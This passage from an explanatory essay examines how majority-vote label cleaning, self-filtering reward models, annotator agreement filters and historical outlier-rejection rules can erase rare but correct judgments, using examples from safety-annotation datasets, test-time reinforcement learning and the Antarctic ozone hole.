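This advantage disappears if the program ignores a text's existing label when it chooses a new one. Majority relabeling does this, because it bases the new label only on the labels around the text. A flipped label is then effectively a pseudo-label. The proof in *The Rich Get Richer* treats pseudo-labels as noisy labels, so the same reasoning about unequal errors applies.

The earlier example of 1,000 correctly labeled household-chemical tips, 700 safe and 300 unsafe, shows the effect repeated cleaning can have. Suppose a program gives every tip in the region the majority label.

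| | Before cleaning | After one pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" labels | 700 | 1,000 |
| "Unsafe" labels | 300 | 0 |
| Wrong labels | 0 | 300 |
| Average agreement with the region | 58% | 100% |

The second pass finds perfect agreement and changes nothing. A developer who concluded that the data are clean would be mistaken, since 30% of the labels are now wrong and none were before. Removing the 300 unsafe tips would also produce perfect agreement, but a model trained on the remaining data would see only safe examples of such advice.

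Smaller neighborhoods only slow this down a little. If each tip takes the majority label of its 11 nearest neighbors, about 78 tips are labeled "unsafe" after the first pass. Only about 23 of these are truly unsafe, and the other 55 are safe tips whose neighbors were mostly labeled unsafe. If the labels are still well mixed, a second pass will remove nearly all 78 "unsafe" labels. Some patches of these labels could survive in real data, because nearby tips share many neighbors and tend to receive the same new label.

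Keeping the original labels makes the loss easy to find. Comparing the first and second passes shows no changes, but a comparison with the originals shows 300, all from "unsafe" to "safe" and all in one region, which is a good reason for a person to look.

### Reward models that select their own data

Developers already use loops like this for preference data. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) describes one for reward models that score responses about images. The pipeline ranks pairs by how strongly a model supports their labels. Among the pairs whose labels conflict with that model's preferences, it flips the labels of the lowest-ranked half. It then keeps the pairs whose labels match the trained reward model's preferences. Next, it trains a new reward model and cleans the combined data again, without the flipping step. If the same reward model is used for both the ranking and the check, every label the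 pipeline flips will pass the check.

In *GRAM-R²* (2025), a reward model labels new pairs in batches and trains on them along with the earlier data. The paper describes the spread of errors from wrong pseudo-labels as a main challenge and filters out unreliable labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) builds its pseudo-labels partly from the average of the model's past ones. Averaging can smooth out a judgment that changes from round to round, but a model that misreads a question about a frozen computer process in every round will look reliable.

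Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested self-selection directly in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with none, 20% or 40% of the labels deliberately flipped. In one version, a single model removed the highest-loss pairs from each batch. In another, two models chose pairs for each other. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

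| Training method | No added errors | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Easy pairs first, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Model filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models filter for each other | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Self-filtering still beat standard training, but it did worse than training on all the pairs, easy ones first. The difference was largest when 40% of the labels were wrong, which is when a filter should be most useful. This is consistent with a model keeping pairs that match its own errors. Filtering by a second model worked much better, although the evidence on correlated errors suggests that two models can make the same mistake. The added errors were random and the scores are averages, so the test can't show whether either filter kept correct labels on rare cases.

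### Correct answers that disappear

Language models can also train without an answer key, using a vote among their own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when there are only two possible answers, the vote tends toward the wrong one whenever the model is right less than half the time. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, which strengthens its majority in the next vote.

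Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked this process problem by problem in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. A small Llama model's average accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but they classed 53.8% of the problems as degraded and only 0.2% as newly learned. Most of the gain came from the model becoming more consistent on problems it could already solve.

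On the problems that ended badly, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. The share of the model's samples that were correct fell from 41.1% while the winning answer was still changing often to 3.3% after it settled. The model had useful knowledge about these hard cases, and training on the majority answer removed it.

The damage was much smaller in a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, which improved from 52.9% to 89.1% on the same problems and got worse on only 0.8% of them. Lin and colleagues reduced the damage in the Llama model partly by giving a small reward to minority answers that received at least a quarter of the votes, though an isolated correct answer would still get no reward.

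### Rare words and unequal errors

Training on generated text can also remove rare outputs without any vote. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own text for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the original. The most common words also became less dominant, so the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by nearly half. A diversity score based on that chance would have improved while rare words disappeared.

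A model that uses fewer distinct words is not always worse. Srivastava found that training on human text could also reduce the number of distinct words a model used while it got better at predicting text. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one report of very fast loss of diversity to software that reused the same random numbers in every generation. Without this fault, five models changed slowly, although three became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high.

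In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on professional biographies that it had completed from short human-written openings. After one round, its accuracy at recognizing professions rose slightly, from 80.1% to 80.8%, but a measure of the gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 15.8, and it reached 19.4 after five rounds. In a second version, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then returned to 13.5 as accuracy fell.

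The model's score on a standard measure of text prediction improved throughout. This is weak evidence of quality, because Proskurina and colleagues calculated the score on each round's training text, most of which the model had written. The results do show that average accuracy can stay steady while errors become more unequal, at least in the early rounds.

Repeated training does not always amplify a model's tendencies. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as misanthropy or superstitious optimism and then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When they trained on generated documents, a trait grew markedly in only 12 of 270 trials, and in most it stayed about the same or faded. With direct preference optimization, traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model and used that model's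 responses as the preferred examples over the original model's. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this.

This is good evidence that not every loop runs out of control. It is weaker evidence that rare cases are safe, because the study measured how strongly a model expressed a trait on average, and a fading trait is itself an example of unusual behavior disappearing.

### What fresh human labels prevent

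A modest amount of human data can stop the general decline. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports a test in which a small GPT model was trained repeatedly on encyclopedia text. The model's output collapsed when it trained only on its own text. When 10% of each round's text came from the original human-written data, diversity stayed close to its level with human text alone, and predictions on test data kept improving.

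Ten percent may still be too little for rare cases. If each round includes 1,000 randomly chosen human examples, a kind of case that occurs once in 5,000 will be absent from about 82% of rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that performance on rare subjects declines early, so a stable overall diversity score does not show that those subjects survived. Developers would need to collect or repeat rare cases on purpose.

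The human labels also have to stay fixed. Arazo and colleagues never let the model change them, so the human labels in every batch could counteract its mistakes. *PerSPL* (2026) applies the same principle to reward models. It keeps the human comparisons in every round, uses only them to calibrate the model's scores, and resets the reward model's weights to random values before the next round. The reset removes old mistakes from the model, but they can still return through the pseudo-labels.

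A cleaning program that can overwrite human labels removes this protection. Suppose all 1,000 household-chemical tips in the region are already labeled "safe", and annotators then add 100 new tips and correctly label 30 of them "unsafe". Because 1,070 of the 1,100 tips are labeled "safe", the next majority vote will change all 30 "unsafe" labels to "safe".

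## When the unusual label is a minority judgment

A correct label can lose a vote before any cleaning program runs. Several annotators often label the same example, and developers usually reduce their answers to one majority label. If seven annotators mark a comment "safe" and three mark it "unsafe", the dataset records "safe", just as it would if all ten had agreed, and no longer shows that the comment was contested.

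Keeping only the majority label changes what a classifier learns. If it trains on all ten votes, its average loss on the comment is −0.3 log *p* − 0.7 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability it gives to "unsafe". This loss is lowest when *p* is 30%. If it trains on the majority label alone, the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches zero.

### Who answers can decide the label

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of ratings on each example. Their DICES-350 dataset contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They had 123 raters in the United States answer 16 safety questions about every conversation, and counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question. They removed 19 raters for poor-quality work. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe"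 and 6% "unsure".

In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. In Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues' *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), 61 of the 104 remaining raters called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence against Black Americans explain the gap.

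With 104 raters, the majority label is "unsafe". But Aroyo and colleagues point out that most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. With three raters, the majority label will be "unsafe" 30% of the time if each rater has a 36% chance of answering "unsafe", and 78% of the time if each has a 70% chance. The label can therefore depend mainly on whom the developer recruits, and a cleaning program that receives only the majority label cannot detect this.

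### How often the minority sees harm

Google's own safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Any raters who had said "unsafe" in that 30% were in the minority, so keeping only the majority label would have discarded their ratings.

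The experts are not necessarily right. They write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company policy while the raters gave opinions. The conversations were also deliberately provocative, so the ratio could differ in ordinary use. Still, some imbalance of this kind is likely wherever raters usually answer "safe", because most votes against the majority will then be for "unsafe".

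Sometimes the minority is right that a post is harmless. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that more conservative annotators were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. If such annotators outnumber people who use the dialect, a majority vote can label harmless posts as toxic. The same can happen with reclaimed slurs.

### How agreement filters score annotators

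Developers also remove whole annotators, with good reason, because some paid workers click through without reading. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) excluded about a quarter of their recruits because they failed attention checks, finished too fast or showed other signs of carelessness. Attention checks do not depend on a person's opinions, but many projects score annotators by their labels. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) compared three such scores.

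Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of examples on which the two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. The filter averages each annotator's kappa scores with all the other annotators and removes those with the lowest averages.

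CrowdTruth scores each annotator by multiplying two measures, their agreement with the other annotators and their agreement with the combined answer for each example. Disagreement lowers the score less when the example is ambiguous, which gives contested cases some protection. Agreement counts for more when the other annotator has a high score. Because these weights depend on the scores, the program recalculates everything until the scores settle. But if two annotators who share a minority view already have low scores, agreeing with each other does little to raise them.

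MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, gives each annotator a competence θ, the probability that they supply the true label instead of "spamming". When spamming, they draw a label from a personal mix, ζ. If the true label is *t*, the probability that the annotator gives label *a* is

P(*a* | *t*) = θ × 1(*a* = *t*) + (1 − θ) × ζ(*a*),

where 1(*a* = *t*) is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The model allows only one true label per example, so it can explain an honest dissenting answer only as spam.

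Suppose most annotators label 80 conversations "safe" and 20 "unsafe". A typical annotator disagrees with the majority on five of the 80. A cautious annotator, who knows about dangers the others have missed, marks 24 of the 80 "unsafe". A third annotator always clicks "safe", and a fourth tosses a coin. The table compares each annotator with the majority label, assuming that MACE treats that label as true.

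| Annotator | Matches the majority | Kappa | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 95% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Cautious | 76% | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Always "safe" | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A filter based on plain agreement would remove the cautious annotator before the one who always clicks "safe". Filters based on kappa or MACE would get that order right here, but both measures still rank the cautious annotator well below the typical one. After removing the obvious spammers, these filters would remove the cautious annotator next.

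### What happened when the filters removed people

To test the filters on real spammers, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets that still included the spammers' answers. Only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. One was DICES-350 with all 123 raters, including the 19 its creators had marked as unreliable. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with 40 marked as spammers. The workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences, so honest answers could differ widely.

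Fleisig and colleagues removed increasing shares of the lowest-scoring annotators and measured how accurately each filter separated spammers from honest annotators. Removing nobody is 85% accurate on DICES-350 and 81% accurate on the survey, because most annotators are honest. A filter can beat that baseline only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. No filter beat it on the survey. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat it while removing fewer than 10% of annotators, but CrowdTruth soon fell below it. The best results came from removing 2% to 4%.

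The filters also reduced the variety of the labels. Fleisig and colleagues measured this with entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is higher when answers are more evenly divided. Entropy is 0.61 for a 70/30 split and 0.33 for a 90/10 split. All three filters generally lowered the average entropy as they removed more people, and CrowdTruth lowered it fastest.

Removing people who click at random also lowers entropy, so lower entropy alone does not prove that a filter removed honest opinions. Better evidence comes from comparing the filtered labels with those of the annotators not marked as spammers. Beyond about 5% removal, every filter moved the average label further from the average among those annotators. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth did so much faster than the other filters.

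Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators. This low limit protects honest dissenters, but it would leave most spammers in both datasets. It allows the removal of at most six of the 123 raters or ten of the 207 workers, so even a perfect filter would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in one dataset and 30 of the 40 in the other.

Most of the spammers gave answers much like everyone else's. Those who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time and were less random than honest annotators. This is a problem for filters that treat unusual disagreement as a sign of spam. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who answered at random, all three filters worked well. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them on DICES-350 but failed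 on the survey.

MACE's formula helps explain the difference. Someone who always answers "safe" stands out only if the estimated true label is sometimes "unsafe". Most of the survey questions had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always chose it appeared to be right nearly every time. Kappa's failure is more surprising, because the formula gives zero for a person who never varies when the other annotator does. But when two spammers both give that same answer every time, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the result may depend on the value the software assigns to these pairs.

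The DICES-350 result is partly circular. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who gave every conversation the same label, which partly explains why the recognizable spammers had such fixed answers. Homan and colleagues add that unusually frequent disagreement was another reason for suspicion, although people checked the suspects by hand before removing them. Some of the 19 removed raters may have been honest dissenters, and if so, this test makes the agreement filters look better than they are. The published counts show that the removals included 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The numbers are small, and the men may have been more careless, but the check changed the group's gender balance.

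### How much groups and individuals differ

Evidence shows that dissent is more common in some groups than in others, so removing dissenters affects those groups more, as well as narrowing the range of opinion. The size of the difference between groups depends on the content and is often smaller than the lynching example suggests.

Sap and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, five of which were anti-Black. The table shows how annotators' traits were associated with their ratings of those five. An *r* of 0 means there is no linear association, and an *r* of 1 or −1 means there is a perfect one. *d* is the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

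| Annotator trait | Rated the posts more offensive | Rated the posts more racist |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger racist beliefs | *r* = −0.51 | *r* = −0.57 |
| Stronger belief that hate speech does harm | *r* = 0.45 | *r* = 0.53 |
| More conservative | *r* = −0.37 | *r* = −0.44 |
| Women compared with men | *d* = 0.32 | *d* = 0.34 |
| Black compared with White | *d* = 0.30 | Not significant |

Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White annotators rated them 3.59. Annotators' racist beliefs alone account for about 26% of the variation in ratings. An annotator's beliefs therefore predict the ratings much better than their race does.

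Ali and colleagues found a modest gender gap in toxicity ratings when 1,095 people in the United States and Germany judged chatbot answers to prompts about gender. A man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times a woman's. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man's chance would be about 45%. Ethnicity and political views had no significant effect on toxicity ratings but did affect other judgments. For example, Black participants were more likely than White participants to rate the same answers as emotionally aware.

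In DICES-350, the clearest differences appear when race and gender are combined. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. Race was the only single trait with significant results. The ratio was 1.26 for White men, who chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters. For Asian women it was 0.54, so they agreed more with outsiders than with each other. But there were only nine White men and nine Asian women, so a few individuals could have shifted either ratio.

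Homan and colleagues combined these raters with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252. They found no clear effect of race alone, but they did find a difference on the most dangerous material. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when they considered it extreme. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. If that pattern is real, a majority vote could override a group's warnings mainly in the cases where they matter most. However, the sample included ten Indigenous raters, so the pattern needs a larger test.

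A newer study, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for caution about strong claims about groups. In it, 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, many of them borderline. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. The design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation is between prompts, but their share is still small.

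Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict each person's ratings of 50 others. Its average error on a 100-point scale was about 20 points when it saw that person's own ratings and 25 when it saw the group's average. A good deal of the disagreement among raters must therefore be consistent rather than random. That doesn't necessarily make it well founded, since someone who misunderstood the instructions could also be consistent.

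### Keeping the disagreement

Many researchers conclude that developers should keep each annotator's vote. Fleisig and colleagues list Barbara Plank, for her 2022 work on "human label variation", among those who consider a single true label an oversimplification for many tasks. The simplest alternative is to record the distribution of votes, which for the lynching conversation would be 59% "unsafe", 34% "safe" and 8% "unsure". Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran instead train one network to predict each annotator's answer separately, which preserves minority views until the final prediction.

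Gordon and colleagues' jury learning also predicts individual answers, but the developer then chooses which people or groups sit on the jury, and in what proportions. On the lynching conversation, a jury of 12 with the White raters' views would cast about four "unsafe" votes on average, and one with the Black raters' views about eight. An evenly mixed jury would cast about six. The developer still has to choose whose judgment counts, but must state that choice explicitly.

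*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for keeping disagreement. It reviews 346 papers on annotation and argues that statistical models often mistake a diversity of views for error. The results from Fleisig and colleagues support this claim for heavy filtering, but much less for MACE when it removes only a few people. Munir and colleagues also argue that annotators' identities fundamentally shape their judgments. The 2.3% in *PluriHarms* suggests that this second claim is too strong if identity means a few survey categories, although beliefs and personal experience may matter more. Their search may also have favored papers sympathetic to their view, since terms such as "epistemic justice" were enough to send a paper to manual screening.

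They also warn that annotators in insecure jobs may give the answer they think the client wants to avoid losing pay. Filters can make this worse, because a worker who knows that disagreement can lead to removal has a reason to guess the majority's answer, and their dissent then never reaches the dataset.

### The case for one rule

A safety classifier has to block a message or let it through, and users need to know which rule applies. On this view, annotators are there to apply the developer's policy, and their misreadings should not change it. Aroyo and colleagues accept that some disagreement comes from rater error, poor task design or low-quality examples. Prabhakaran and colleagues also say that researchers need better ways to separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by, for instance, a lack of training.

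Careless rating alone can produce what looks like a minority judgment. Suppose 15% of raters choose between "safe" and "unsafe" at random, and everyone else correctly calls a conversation safe. About 7.5% of the votes will still be "unsafe". With three raters per conversation, at least one will vote "unsafe" about 21% of the time. A single dissenting vote out of three is therefore weak evidence that a case is contested, but 30 out of 104 would be very hard to explain by carelessness at this rate.

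Some sincere disagreement may not deserve equal weight. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators with stronger racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. They were not being careless, but few developers would want a classifier to give their ratings the same influence as everyone else's. Labels organized by group can also hide minority views within each group. For example, 30% of the Black raters did not call the lynching conversation unsafe.

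Those who want to keep the votes can reply that a single rule does not require a majority label. A developer could block any message that at least 30% of reliable raters consider harmful, and use a higher threshold where false alarms are a serious problem. Developers can also keep a vote on record without giving it equal weight. A clearer policy would not settle every case either, since, as Sap and colleagues note, annotators given a fixed definition of hate speech have still disagreed widely.

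Ali and colleagues tested whether the way ratings are combined affects a trained model. They combined their toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven language models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
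| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Part of the gap probably comes from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so the unanimous version would contain only about 260 answers, while the full version has 5,475 ratings. Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare because each gives at most one rating per answer. Averaging did much better than majority voting and nearly as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from letting minority ratings influence the label at all. But the test measured only average toxicity, so it cannot show whether the models learned any particular group's view of harm.

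The case for a single rule is therefore stronger for the deployed classifier than for the stored dataset. A developer who keeps every vote can calculate the majority label at any time, or change the threshold after discovering that a group's warnings were sound. The developer can do neither if the dataset contains only the majority label.

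## The dispute over discarding outlying measurements in physical science

Astronomers and surveyors faced a similar problem long before computers. They measured the same quantity many times and averaged the results, but sometimes one reading lay far from the rest and could distort the average. If they discarded it, they were treating it as wrong mainly because it disagreed with the others, which is also how most cleaning programs judge a label.

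Discarding outlying measurements could change the result a great deal. In the 1750s, the mathematician Roger Boscovich compared measurements from different latitudes to estimate how much the earth is flattened at the poles. Averaging all ten comparisons gave a flattening of 1/255, but leaving out the two that differed most from the rest gave 1/195. Boscovich reported both figures but was not satisfied with either.

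### From Bernoulli to Chauvenet

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected to discarding outlying measurements in a paper published in 1778. He saw no clear line between readings to reject and readings to keep, and he warned that a rejected reading might be the one that would best have corrected the others. He accepted rejecting a reading when something had gone wrong during the observation, as long as the observer doubted the reading before comparing it with the rest.

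Bernoulli also questioned the plain average. He assumed that small errors are more likely than large ones and looked for the value that made the whole set of readings most probable. But he chose a semicircular error curve, which gives distant readings more weight than near ones, so his method did nearly the opposite of rejecting outliers.

The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because it lay far from the fitted value. According to Anscombe's *Rejection of Outliers* (1960), Bessel thought that only following this rule strictly could keep arbitrary choices out of the results.

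The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce also wanted to avoid arbitrary choices, but by calculation. His criterion of 1852 compares two explanations of *n* readings. In one, all the errors follow the normal curve. In the other, *k* of the readings are abnormal and only the rest follow it. The astronomer should reject the *k* suspect readings if

P(all *n* errors) < P(the other *n* − *k* errors) × P(exactly *k* abnormal readings).

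Removing a distant reading always makes the remaining errors look more probable, so the criterion needs the last factor to avoid rejecting too many readings. Peirce's formula puts that factor at about 0.003 for two abnormal readings out of 15. The criterion tests several suspect readings together, which, as MathWorld notes, makes it harder for one extreme reading to mask another.

George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, attacked Peirce's criterion in 1856. The normal curve allows for a few large errors, so observers should expect some. Airy argued that a calculation from this curve could not justify rejecting a reading without other evidence that the observation had gone wrong. Joseph Winlock, an American astronomer, defended Peirce the same year. He replied that Peirce had asked whether large errors were better explained as abnormal readings, and had not treated them as impossible.

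Winlock made the stronger logical argument, since comparing two explanations is a reasonable way to judge a suspect reading. But the comparison assumes that ordinary errors follow the normal curve and that Peirce's formula gives a sensible probability for abnormal ones. A few readings cannot confirm either assumption, so Airy's demand for an independent reason to discard a reading is still reasonable.

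In 1863, the American astronomer William Chauvenet published a simpler rule alongside Peirce's. It rejects a reading at distance *d* from the average if

*n* × P(a deviation of at least *d*) < 1/2.

The astronomer can discard a reading if the expected number of readings that far out, among *n* good ones, is less than one half. With ten readings, the probability of a reading that far out has to be below 5%, so the cutoff is about 1.96 standard deviations. The cutoff rises to 2.81 with 100 readings and 3.48 with 1,000.

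This rule often rejects good readings. If the true value and standard deviation are known and all ten readings are good, the chance of rejecting at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The chance is about the same for larger sets, because the cutoff is designed to reject an average of half a good reading per set. Anscombe observes that later statisticians mostly chose much lower rejection rates, and that nobody explained why any particular rate was right.

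### How one rejection leads to another

Chauvenet thought Peirce's criterion better suited to cases with several doubtful readings. An astronomer who instead reapplies Chauvenet's rule after each rejection changes the standard each time. The discarded reading had inflated the standard deviation, so the remaining readings now seem farther out relative to the smaller standard deviation.

One of Peirce's own examples shows this. In 1846, a Lieutenant Herndon measured the apparent size of Venus 15 times, with errors ranging from −1.40 to 1.01 seconds of arc. The table shows the results of applying Chauvenet's rule repeatedly to these measurements, using the modern formula for the standard deviation.

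| Pass | Readings | Standard deviation | Cutoff, in standard deviations | Most distant reading | Its distance, in standard deviations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.55 | 2.13 | −1.40 | 2.57 | Rejected |
| 2 | 14 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 1.01 | 2.22 | Rejected |
| 3 | 13 | 0.32 | 2.07 | 0.63 | 1.80 | Kept |

On the first pass, the reading of 1.01 was 1.80 standard deviations from the average and passed easily. Before the second pass, the reading stayed the same and the average moved slightly closer to it, but the standard deviation shrank by more than a quarter, and the cutoff fell a little because there were fewer readings.

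The trimming stopped after two rejections here, but it can reject more when a set contains many moderately distant readings. Peirce's criterion also rejected both readings, so the second rejection may have been right. But the repeated rule would also have rejected a good reading in the same position. A cleaning program has the same problem if it recalculates its standard from data it has already cleaned.

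### Rejection as insurance

Anscombe argued that earlier writers had confused finding out whether bad readings occur with protecting against them. A statistical test can help a scientist find out whether they occur in a certain kind of work. But a chemist who applies a rejection rule every day already believes that they occur and wants protection from them, so Anscombe compared the rule to a householder's fire insurance.

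The premium of a rule for discarding outlying readings is the percentage by which it increases the variance of the final estimate when every reading is good. Its protection is the reduction in mean squared error when some readings are bad. If the premium is small and the protection is good, an experimenter who knows that bad readings occur can accept the rule without knowing exactly how often, just as a householder can buy fire insurance without knowing the exact frequency of fires.

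Suppose a chemist takes ten readings with a known standard deviation σ. By Anscombe's approximate formula, a cutoff of about 3.0σ carries a premium of 2%. Now suppose that one reading has an extra error of *b* standard deviations. Without a rejection rule, the mean squared error of the average is

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + *b*² / *n*).

If *b* is 10, the mean squared error of the average of all ten readings is 11 times what it would be if they were all good. The rule would almost certainly reject the bad reading, and the average of the other nine would have a mean squared error only 1.11 times as large. This is excellent protection from a rule that raises the mean squared error by 2% when all the readings are good.

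By the same formula, the premium for Chauvenet's cutoff of 1.96σ is roughly a quarter. The chemist would lose about as much precision as by throwing away two of the ten readings every time. The lower cutoff catches smaller errors, but that is worth the lost precision only if bad readings are common.

The policy can also be worthless when there are too few readings to show how much good ones vary. With three readings and an unknown standard deviation, a chemist who accepts a 2% premium can reject an extreme reading only if it lies more than 82 times as far from the middle one as the third reading does. A reading that is wrong by 79 standard deviations would then have about an even chance of being kept. Anscombe calls such a rule "utterly useless and absurd". Rare cases in a dataset present a similar difficulty, because a program has few examples of what is normal for them.

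Anscombe also separated errors from real variation. If a researcher measures the heights of people at a workplace, an outlying figure may come from a slip with the ruler, from measuring someone who doesn't work there, or from a worker who is very tall. The researcher can forget a reading known to be a blunder, but should report the tall worker's height even if the main calculation leaves it out. The figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

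### What happened with historical measurements

Statisticians have also looked for ways to limit the influence of outlying readings without judging each one. A trimmed mean, for example, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. It is a robust estimator, meaning that a few bad readings should not change it much.

Most tests of these methods had used mathematical theory or simulated data. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, instead used 20 sets of historical measurements of quantities that are now known accurately. The measurements came from studies of the distance to the sun (1761), the density of the earth (1798) and the speed of light (around 1880). He applied 11 estimators to each set and compared the results with modern values.

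Light trimming did somewhat better than the plain average, but the plain average compared well with many of the newer methods. That would be surprising if wild readings were the main problem. Many of these data sets had a bias that affected every reading, which an estimator cannot remove.

To measure the speed of light, Simon Newcomb timed it 66 times over a path of about 7.4 kilometers. Two of the times were unusually short. *Newcomb, self-educated polymath, and his data* shows that discarding the more extreme one makes the other look as if it should be discarded too. On the scale statisticians use for these data, the average of all 66 is 26.2, and discarding both outliers raises it to 27.8. The modern value is 33.0, so discarding them, even if correct, would have removed less than a quarter of the error.

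Agreement among labels has the same weakness when most annotators misread a text in the same way.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

Teachers and statisticians often cite the discovery of the ozone hole as a warning about automatic rejection. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. They used a ground-based instrument at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but NASA had not announced the fall. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, explains that NASA scientists had programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

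The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim investigated the story that NASA's software had discarded low ozone readings over Antarctica. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990), he published a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never threw readings away, but flagged those below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, as possibly wrong. Before 1983, nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low. McPeters traced the story to a mistaken answer that a colleague gave in a television interview.

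The flag also reflected a limit in how the software calculated ozone. The software compared the ultraviolet light measured by the satellite with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered ozone totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). It could not reliably calculate values far outside that range, so a very low result might have come from an instrument fault or from an atmosphere unlike any of the profiles.

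NASA was running about nine months behind, so it did not process the October 1983 data until the middle of 1984. The team then noticed a sudden increase in flags over Antarctica and looked for an independent measurement. The only suitable published data came from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 Dobson units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its operators had taken them at the wrong wavelengths. *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument* (1986), a report on the quality of the satellite data, records the same conflict between the two instruments.

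Halley Bay did not send its data to the archive NASA used. One of the British scientists wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values, but the letter went to a center that did not handle the satellite data. In October 1984, new measurements from the South Pole agreed with the satellite. The NASA team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper appeared, and presented a map of the ozone hole in August 1985. NASA's fuller analysis, published in 1986 after the team added lower-ozone profiles, found that the October minimum had fallen by 40% in seven years.

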